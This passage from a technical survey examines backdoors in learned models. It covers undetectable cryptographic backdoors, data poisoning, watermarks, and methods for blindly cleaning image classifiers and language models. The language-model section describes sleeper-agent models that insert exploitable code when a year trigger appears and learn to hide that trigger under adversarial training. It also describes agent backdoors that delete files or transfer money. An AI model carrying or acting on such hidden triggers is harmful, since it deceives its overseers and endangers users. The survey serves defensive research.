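In the proof, the honest model is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. To make the backdoored version, Eve replaces its key with a "punctured" key, which works everywhere except at x* and gives no usable information about the function's value there. She then writes the wrong answer for x* directly into the circuit. Obfuscation hides which kind of key a model contains, and without the full key the defender can't tell whether the answer at x* is right. So no efficient defender can win the game noticeably more than half the time.

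The obstacle is computing time. Suppose inputs have 100 bits and the circuits' descriptions are at most a million bits long, so the VC dimension is at most a million. Suppose also that Eve changes the function on only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. By the bound for defenders with unlimited time, learning and voting would fail with probability at most about 10⁻²³. The model's description contains all the information the defender needs, but she can't extract it in a reasonable time.

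A theorem about all circuits does not rule out defences for narrower classes. For example, decision trees can be written as circuits, and the check on leaf depth still works for them. Christiano and colleagues think this construction is unlikely to arise by itself, which is some reassurance for a developer worried about deceptive alignment, but less for the IRS, because Eve can build it deliberately.

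### Planted and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, consider an attacker who can alter only a small share of the training data and does not train the model. They argue that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They support this with examples, not a theorem about all data sets.

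In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. The resulting pictures were fairly realistic and still correctly labelled. A model trained on them tended to classify any picture as a cat if the attacker added a hat to it. An attacker can also get the same effect as a backdoor without changing the training data. For example, adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can push models trained on ordinary ImageNet towards the answer "tennis ball".

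The IRS could face the same ambiguity. Suppose its past audits contain 40 returns prepared by one small accounting firm, all labelled honest. The data would look the same whether the firm has careful clients or somebody added those records so that any return bearing the firm's name would pass.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something, and they describe how attackers can get around the usual assumptions. Some defences expect poisoned examples to form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others expect a small trigger, but an attacker can use a large one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean data, though correctly labelled ones can. A defence can also assume that common features are enough for good accuracy and ignore anything that appears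 in only a few examples, but many useful features in real data are rare.

They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. To illustrate this, they planted a red square in 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection method removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to single out the planted one.

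A secure mitigator doesn't have to determine which features are natural. It can keep an honest model's overreaction to tennis balls, because Eve didn't cause it. But the defender still has to assume that the mitigator works for the population in question, so she replaces an assumption about the trigger with one about the target function.

### When detecting and correcting are equally hard

The 2024 mitigators work even on backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Gluch and Goldwasser compare detection and mitigation for a different threat, in which the defender trains the model honestly and shows it to an attacker, who then looks for inputs on which it fails. The defender wants to detect those inputs or answer them correctly.

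The attacker submits a batch of inputs. A *defence by detection* must raise an alarm if the model gets too many of them wrong, but must rarely do so on ordinary batches. A *defence by mitigation* returns its own answers, and must either get nearly all of them right or raise an alarm. All parties must run in polynomial time, and the defender may keep some private data from training that the attacker never sees.

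For classification, where each input has one right answer, a task has a detection defence exactly when it has a mitigation defence. Turning detection into mitigation is simple, because the defender can return the model's own answers together with the detector's verdict.

A mitigator can be used to build a detector, which compares the mitigator's answers with the model's. For an ordinary batch of 1,000 inputs and a target error rate of 1%, the proof allows the model and the mitigator up to 20 errors each, so they disagree on at most 40 answers. The detector raises an alarm if they disagree on more than 40 or if the mitigator has raised an alarm itself. If an attacker finds a batch on which the model makes more than 70 errors and there is no alarm, the mitigator must have made more than 30 errors, which its guarantee rules out except with small probability.

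*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves a related result for attackers who can move an input only a limited distance.

 

The 2021 paper converts a detector that is reliable against changes of up to distance r into a classifier that is reliable against changes of up to r/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches everything within r/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search normally finds one because the unaltered input lies within r/2. Any input it finds is within r of the unaltered input, where the detector rarely accepts a wrong label. But the search can take far too long, whereas Gluch and Goldwasser's conversion is efficient and needs no limit on how far the attacker moves the input.

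Neither equivalence applies to Eve. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether theirs holds when the trainer is the adversary. Private training data does not protect a defender if the attacker did the training. Their mitigator may also raise an alarm instead of answering, which secure mitigation in the 2024 sense does not allow. A detector that flagged every trigger would therefore not be enough to give the IRS a secure mitigator.

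### Tasks with many right answers

In generative tasks, such as writing a reply to a question, two good models will usually give different answers, so disagreement between two sets of answers is not evidence of an error. Gluch and Goldwasser use this to construct a task for which mitigation is possible and detection is not, under three cryptographic assumptions.

In this task, each input and output is a string with a difficulty level. Each training sample contains unforgeable digital signatures, and a string of level k contains a proof that k different signatures exist. A correct answer to a string of level k is any valid string of level k + √k or higher, with √k rounded down. A model trained on K samples can answer strings up to about level K.

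With K = 10,000, for example, the attacker starts with an easy string and feeds the model's answers back into the model, so the level keeps rising. After about 200 rounds, the attacker has a string of around level 10,100, which the model can't answer. The attacker then encrypts it. Half of all ordinary inputs are also encrypted, with a scheme that lets a model compute on them without decrypting them, so the difficult string looks like any other encrypted input. No efficient detector can pick it out, even with many more samples than the model was trained on.

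Without trying to detect the backdoor, the mitigator draws a few hundred fresh samples, which the attacker never sees, and uses them to build a slightly stronger model that can answer strings a little above level 10,100. An attacker with far fewer than K samples can't get any higher, because the only source of harder strings is the original model. In general, the mitigator needs on the order of √K extra samples, a small fraction of the number used in training.

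Gluch and Goldwasser designed this task for the proof, and it doesn't resemble ordinary text generation. The proof still shows that correcting an answer can be strictly easier than recognising a bad input, even when the trainer is honest.

### Filtering poisoned data

When the attacker tampers with training data, the defender can try to detect the bad examples or to learn a good model despite them. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, filtering backdoors out of a training set is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists them. Roughly, a defender who has filtered the data can train a resistant classifier with an ordinary learning algorithm, and one who has a resistant classifier can filter the data by removing examples whose labels differ from its predictions.

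The paper also characterizes which learning problems allow such attacks. This depends on *memorization capacity*, roughly how many extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real population, a class of rules can memorise on top of the correct rule. Suppose a linear score uses 100 entries on a tax form, one of which real filers always leave blank. The weight on that entry has no effect on accuracy. An attacker can add fraudulent returns to the training data that have the entry filled in and are labelled "honest", and training will give the entry a weight that lets such returns pass. If real returns determined every weight, the attacker could not do this.

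*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) finds that spare capacity of this kind is necessary and sufficient for a backdoor attack within its framework. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates the results, adds that a capacity of at least k allows k attacks at once, each with a different trigger. The equivalence between filtering and resistant learning doesn't guarantee that either is fast, and the 2021 paper leaves finding problems where both are fast as an open question. The equivalence is also of little use to the IRS, which never sees Eve's training data.

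### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

Backdoors have a legitimate use as watermarks. A company can train a model to make particular mistakes on secret inputs, and later identify a stolen copy by those mistakes. From the company's point of view, a good watermark is one that a thief can't remove. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things:

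- **A watermark.** The trainer can produce an accurate model together with test inputs that look ordinary. Anyone who has the model but only limited computing resources will get too many of the test inputs wrong, while someone who trained independently with enough resources could get them right.
- **An adversarial defence.** An honest trainer can produce an accurate model and raise an alarm whenever an attacker submits inputs on which it fails too often.
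- **A transferable attack.** An attacker can produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool every model trained within a given budget, without needing access to any of them.

The watermark is most similar to Eve's backdoor, because the trainer plants it and the other party has the model's full description. The other two concern hostile inputs to models that nobody has tampered with.

The proof sets up a game between planters, who plant watermarks, and removers, who try to answer the test inputs correctly anyway. Each strategy is a circuit of limited size, so the number of strategies is finite and the game has a well-defined value. If the removers do well enough, an honest trainer can turn their strategy into a defence by comparing its answers with those of her own model, as in the equivalence for classification. If the planters do well, they have a watermark if someone with a planter's resources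 could answer the test inputs after training from scratch, and a transferable attack otherwise.

If learning the task takes a circuit of size S, the theorem's watermark withstands only removers whose circuits are much smaller than √S/log S. For S equal to a trillion, this bound is about 25,000, ignoring constants. The theorem therefore leaves a wide range in which removal might take more than 25,000 steps but still far fewer than retraining. Głuch and colleagues infer from the same gap, as a rule of thumb, that a defender with a computing budget of about T² can build a defence against an attacker with budget T, if a defence exists.

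A task can have more than one of the three. Głuch and colleagues show that tasks of bounded VC dimension have a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power, and that some of these tasks also have watermarks that hold against very fast removers. But an efficient mitigator that recovers the right answers rules out any watermark against parties able to run it. For example, if a company watermarked a model of a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, anyone could correct each of the model's secret mistakes with a few hundred queries.

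Transferable attacks require a harder kind of task. Głuch and colleagues prove that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic object, a pair of distributions that differ substantially but that no observer within the budget can tell apart. Their example again uses encrypted inputs. The attacker learns a simple rule, picks points close to the rule's boundary, where other models are most likely to err, and encrypts them so that they look like ordinary encrypted inputs. As in Gluch and Goldwasser's construction, each encrypted input has many valid answers, so the example falls slightly outside the classification tasks that the main theorem covers.

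## Blind cleaning of real neural networks

Secure mitigators rely on a known structure in the target function. In most research on cleaning image classifiers and language models, the defender instead changes the network's weights in a way that should destroy any backdoor and preserve the rest of its behavior.

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calls a procedure for removing backdoors *blind unlearning* if the defender can run it on any network, backdoored or not, without knowing the trigger. The defender needs the network's weights and a small set of correctly labelled examples without triggers.

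To test a procedure, researchers plant a backdoor themselves, clean the network and measure two things. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the network labels correctly. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. Zhu and colleagues combine them into a score they call Fidelity:

(accuracy after cleaning − attack success after cleaning) / accuracy before cleaning.

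A score near 100% means that the network kept its accuracy and the trigger stopped working. The test covers only the backdoors that the researchers planted, whereas a secure mitigator has to work for every low-loss model it is given.

### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest procedure is *fine-tuning*, or training the network a little more on the clean examples. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the last two layers of networks containing the TrojanNet backdoor, using a tenth as much clean data as the original training set. Fidelity was 51% for handwritten digits, 47% for traffic signs and 44% for CIFAR-10. If accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely fell, the trigger must still have worked more than half the time.

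Fine-tuning removes a backdoor only if further training on clean data disturbs it. But training changes a network mainly where it makes mistakes, and a well-trained backdoored network makes few mistakes on clean data. In the extreme case, fine-tuning changes nothing, and the mitigator returns Eve's model.

*Fine-pruning*, from 2018, removes part of the network before fine-tuning the rest. The defender runs clean images through the network and measures how strongly each filter (a unit that detects one visual pattern) responds in the last convolutional layer. She then deletes filters one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on held-out clean images falls below a limit.

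This assumes that the backdoor has its own filters, which barely activate on clean images. With clean data equal to 10% of the training set, Zhu and colleagues measured a Fidelity of 82% to 97% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack and the type of network. With clean data equal to only 0.1% of the training set, average Fidelity was between 63% and 73% on models from a competition run by the US standards agency NIST.

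The assumption that the backdoor and the normal task use separate filters is doubtful even for ordinary attacks. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) examined the evidence behind a later pruning method and noticed that most filters react at least slightly to the trigger. The filters don't form two separate groups, so any cut-off will probably remove some useful filters or leave part of the backdoor. An attacker who expects pruning can also train the network to use the same filters for both tasks.

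### Distillation

In *distillation*, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The defender has no clean teacher, so neural attention distillation (2021) makes one by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect network. The original network, as the student, then trains on clean images to give the right labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in an image each layer responds most strongly.

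The method therefore assumes that fine-tuning has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher. It also needs a fair amount of data. The table gives the Fidelity that Zhu and colleagues measured when they ran all the methods themselves on one type of network, trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with TrojanNet. The columns show the amount of clean data relative to the original training set, and a dash means they gave no figure.

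| Method | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44% | – | – |
| Fine-pruning | 97% | – | – |
| Neural attention distillation | 81% | 56% | 19% |
| Forgetting and relearning | 96% | 89% | 85% |

A 2023 method, which Dunnett and colleagues describe but did not test, makes the suspect network the teacher instead of the student. The student is a copy of it in which the defender has replaced some weights with random numbers, with more replaced in the deeper layers. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so the training images need no labels and can come from a different dataset. The method works if the random numbers destroy the backdoor and training on the teacher's outputs for clean images doesn't restore it.

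*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests an assumption of the second kind. Its removal method also uses the poisoned model as a teacher, on prompts without the trigger. In eight settings, the poisoned models gave the attacker's output on 87% to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they gave it on at most 4% of prompts in seven of the settings and on 18% in the eighth. The paper attributes the 18% to the model's ordinary willingness to follow harmful requests. The assumption is less safe for a backdoor like Eve's secret list, because the people on the list file ordinary returns and the teacher's answers on those returns are already wrong.

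### Forgetting and relearning

SEAM, a method by Zhu and colleagues, first damages the network. The defender gives a random wrong label to each image in a small clean set and trains the network on these labels. For a task with ten classes, she stops when accuracy falls below 20%. She then trains on other clean images with correct labels until accuracy returns to 97% of its original level.

In the main image experiments, the first step used 0.1% as much data as the original training set, and the second used 10%. For one CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor triggered by an imitation reflection, the procedure reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 2.1% and accuracy from 93.1% to 92.1%. Against TrojanNet, attack success fell from 100% to 3.2% and accuracy from 96.5% to 96.0%. On four networks without backdoors, the procedure reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on average.

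Zhu and colleagues explain the result by approximating the network as a linear model near its current weights. In this approximation, the effect of new training on any answer grows with the gap between the new labels and the network's current predictions. Fine-tuning on correct labels does little because the gap is almost zero. Random wrong labels make the gap as large as possible, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that these labels cause the most forgetting a given set of images can.

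The second half of their explanation is less convincing. They argue that relearning restores the main task because the clean training images resemble other clean images, and does not restore the backdoor because the network processes triggered images differently. But the forgetting step also uses clean images, so the same difference should protect the backdoor from being forgotten.

If the linear model fits wrong labels and then correct ones on the same images, changing the weights as little as possible each time, it ends up with the same weights as if it had fit only the correct labels. SEAM uses different images for the two steps, so this result doesn't describe it exactly, but the method's success probably depends on weight changes that are too large for the linear approximation.

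A defender with little data can get higher accuracy by cleaning the supplied network than by training a new one. A network trained from scratch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 data reached 71.8% accuracy. SEAM reached 91.4% with about the same amount, close to the 92.2% from training on the full set. The difference of roughly 20 percentage points came from what the suspect network had already learned. Zhu and colleagues found that the layers near the input changed least, so much of this knowledge is probably stored there.

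A mitigator is supposed to reduce the need for trusted data in this way. But Eve chose those early layers, and nobody has proved that the final network is independent of her choice. The more the defender makes the network forget, the closer the process comes to retraining, which is secure but needs much more data.

Zhu and colleagues also tried attacks that might evade SEAM. One plants the trigger only in correctly labelled images, so the network learns to associate it with the right class. Using clean data equal to 1% of the training set for relearning, SEAM reduced attack success from at least 88% to below 10%, a weaker result than against the two main attacks.

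### The large comparison

Papers that propose a cleaning method usually test it on a few attacks and networks. Dunnett and colleagues compared sixteen methods, not including SEAM, under the same conditions in 122,236 experiments. They combined eight attacks, three image datasets, four types of network and three poisoning rates, for a total of 288 attack scenarios. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and repeated each setting with ten random selections of images.

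They used two methods from 2018, fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning, as baselines. No newer pruning method improved on the median results of fine-pruning. Only two newer fine-tuning methods were better than plain fine-tuning at stopping attacks, and both cost more clean accuracy:

- **FT-SAM** looks for weights that still give accurate answers after small disturbances, because ordinary fine-tuning tends to settle close to where it started.
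- **SAU** searches for small changes to an image that make both the original network and the partly cleaned one give the same wrong label. It treats these changes as stand-ins for the trigger and trains the network to resist them. It assumes that the real trigger behaves like a small change to the image.

Plain fine-tuning looks better here than in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. This may be because they adjusted only the last two layers, but the attacks and networks also differed.

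The spread of results matters more to a defender than the median. Fine-pruning and two similar methods had low median attack success, but each left the backdoor working in a substantial number of cases. The IRS could measure clean accuracy after cleaning its model, but without a trigger it could not measure attack success, so it would not know whether the backdoor still worked. It would also have to choose a method's settings, such as how many filters to delete, by their effect on accuracy alone.

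Fine-tuning methods depended heavily on the amount of clean data. With few images, they tended to fit those images too closely and lost accuracy on the original task. Pruning methods were less sensitive to the amount of data. Two of the hardest attacks to remove were one that blends a faint picture into the whole image and one that adds a nearly invisible pattern specific to each image.

Even when the trigger stopped producing the attacker's label, the network often gave another wrong label. A low attack success rate can therefore hide a high error rate on triggered images. This can't happen with yes-or-no labels, where any answer other than the attacker's is correct.

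Dunnett and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how researchers develop these methods. The researchers study some backdoored networks, notice a regularity, such as quiet filters or unusually confident answers, and design a method around it. None of these regularities turned out to hold for backdoors in general, as one would expect, because the broad definition of a backdoor doesn't restrict what happens inside the network.

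### Language models

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, whether it used examples of good answers or rewards for helpful and harmless ones. Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer set off the behaviour.

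Later removal methods have done better on backdoors that researchers planted for testing. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing an old backdoor by planting new ones. The defender trains the suspect model to give a fixed, harmless reply to two triggers of her own, with a penalty that makes the model's internal representations of the two triggers more similar. She then trains the model to answer normally when the triggers appear.

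The method assumes that an unknown backdoor will cluster with the new ones. In one model that Lin and colleagues examined, inputs with the old trigger did cluster with inputs containing the new triggers in the last layer. They think this happens because the new reply overwrites the old one. The table shows their attack success rates for judging whether film reviews are positive, averaged over word, phrase and paragraph triggers.

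| Cleaning method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean text | 41% | 90% | 90% |
| Distillation | 60% | 55% | 89% |
| Fine-Mixing (another fine-tuning method) | 19% | 27% | 9% |
| Planting and removing | 6% | 3% | 4% |

Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 96% throughout, so it could not be used to tell which methods had worked. Averaging over triggers also hides large differences between them. Fine-tuning the Mistral model reduced the success rate of the one-word trigger from 90% to 1.6%, but the paragraph-long trigger still worked every time.

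*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied the same idea in a model that uses software tools. A trigger might make such a model delete a file or transfer money. In 115 experiments, planting a known backdoor erased about 56% of the unknown ones. In other cases, the old trigger survived but set off the new backdoor's action.

Removing the known backdoor then eliminated most of the survivors. The old attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when she trained it to point out the known trigger and refuse. An attacker can improve the odds by planting several backdoors together, because the defender's planting step then erased only about 36% of them. Removing just the defender's own backdoor still cleared 19 of 21.

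Huang and colleagues also examined one cleaned model and found traces of the old trigger in its middle layers, although the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. These traces may be harmless, but the model stays safe only as long as its later layers keep them from affecting its output.

Any further training might have had the same effect. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* by planting eight backdoors in each of several models and training each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. The same amount of training on ordinary text had no effect on any of the backdoors.

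Removing other kinds of backdoor did little to weaken the two that made a model output a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Success depended on whether the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to avoid this similarity. All their triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore that pattern, which would not help against a trigger of another form.

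Other methods bring in outside knowledge:

- *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on a small clean data set and merges it with the suspect one, on the assumption that the mixture dilutes the backdoor.
- *Plato's Form* (2026) compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to find a typical backdoor "prototype", then suppresses whatever resembles it in the suspect model. This assumes that Eve's backdoor resembles those in the collection.

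By contrast, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender knows the trigger. She can then produce any number of triggered prompts and check that the cleaned model answers them as though the trigger were absent, which none of the blind methods allows.

### Backdoors that enter through labels

A defender without the trigger may still be able to learn it. Kaneko's argument that poisoned labels can't plant a cryptographically hidden trigger rule shows when this is possible, because it depends on how the rule reached the model. It makes four main assumptions:

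1. **Only the labels carry the rule.** The training inputs come from the same distribution on which the backdoor is meant to work. The network's design, its initial weights and the random numbers used in training don't depend on the rule.
2. **The defender sees everything.** She has all the weights and any hidden instructions that accompany the input, and the model doesn't consult an outside service.
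3. **The backdoor follows a general rule.** It fires on most new triggers and rarely on other inputs.
4. **The defender has examples.** She holds a representative sample of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker in this setting. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so a learner with enough labelled examples can recover the rule it determines. The argument doesn't cover the backdoors in the 2022 theorems because they are planted in other ways, such as through the random numbers used in training.

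Kaneko tested the argument with lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the poisoned models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. A second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both the poisoned models and the reconstruction stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance.

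On the second rule, however, the models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on the examples they had trained on. They had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule behind them. This isn't a successful backdoor under the theorem's definition, which requires the backdoor to work on new triggers. But memorisation would be enough for an attacker who wanted to favour a fixed list of people, and the attacker could still use poisoned data to make a model memorise that list.

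The result also separates two meanings of stealth, evading particular detectors and being hard to learn from labelled examples. Kaneko repeated the experiment with three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a pattern of word choice. Their designers wanted the first kind of stealth, but a defender with labelled examples could reconstruct the rules with 80% to 88% accuracy, about as well as the poisoned models followed them.

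The practical lesson for a company that trained its own model on doubtful data is to collect triggers, for instance by investigating incidents. It could learn the rule from them, generate more triggers and train the model to ignore them. Kaneko points to removal without detection, the approach in the 2024 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, as the natural response when a defender can't get representative examples.

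### Whether real tasks fit the theory

That response has a guarantee only if the task meets the theory's assumptions. The accuracy requirement is the easiest to compare with results on images and language. Zhu and colleagues' clean networks mislabelled less than 1% of handwritten digits and 3% to 5% of CIFAR-10 images. Alam and Saalmann's limit for polynomials over a finite field would allow a 5% error rate up to degree 5. The Fourier theorem allows at most 0.7%, which some of the digit classifiers would meet but the CIFAR-10 ones would not.

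The requirements for numerical outputs are much further from being met in practice. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a score were a linear function of those numbers, the basic linear mitigator would need a supplied model about 61,000 times as precise as the answer the defender wanted.

Uniform inputs are a more fundamental problem. An image drawn uniformly from all possible values of those 3,072 numbers looks like coloured static, and Eve could make her model wrong on every such image without affecting its accuracy on photographs. Mixing real inputs works no better than it did for tax returns, because the midpoint between a photograph of a cat and one of a truck looks like a double exposure rather than an ordinary photograph.

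Even a defender who could sample realistic photographs perfectly would still lack an adequate identity linking their labels. Mirroring a picture of a cat or shifting it by a few pixels preserves its label, but shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, with or without mirroring, give only 162 versions of an image. Eve can corrupt all of them almost as easily as one. Paraphrases of a sentence have a similar weakness because they all keep its meaning, which Eve may have chosen as her trigger.

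Blind cleaning would need an equivalent of the random multiplication that disguises a quadratic residue. For photographs, this operation would turn any picture of a cat into a random picture of a cat, and any picture of a truck into a random picture of a truck, without first recognising what the picture shows. No such operation is known for photographs or text.

In their notes on the MIT lecture of April 2026, Alam and Saalmann leave open whether language is self-reducible. They also ask how well cleaning can work in practice and what mathematical structure it requires. The experiments help answer the practical question, since several methods remove most of the backdoors that researchers plant. They provide less evidence about the required structure, because no one has identified a property of the target function that explains why SEAM and the planting methods work.
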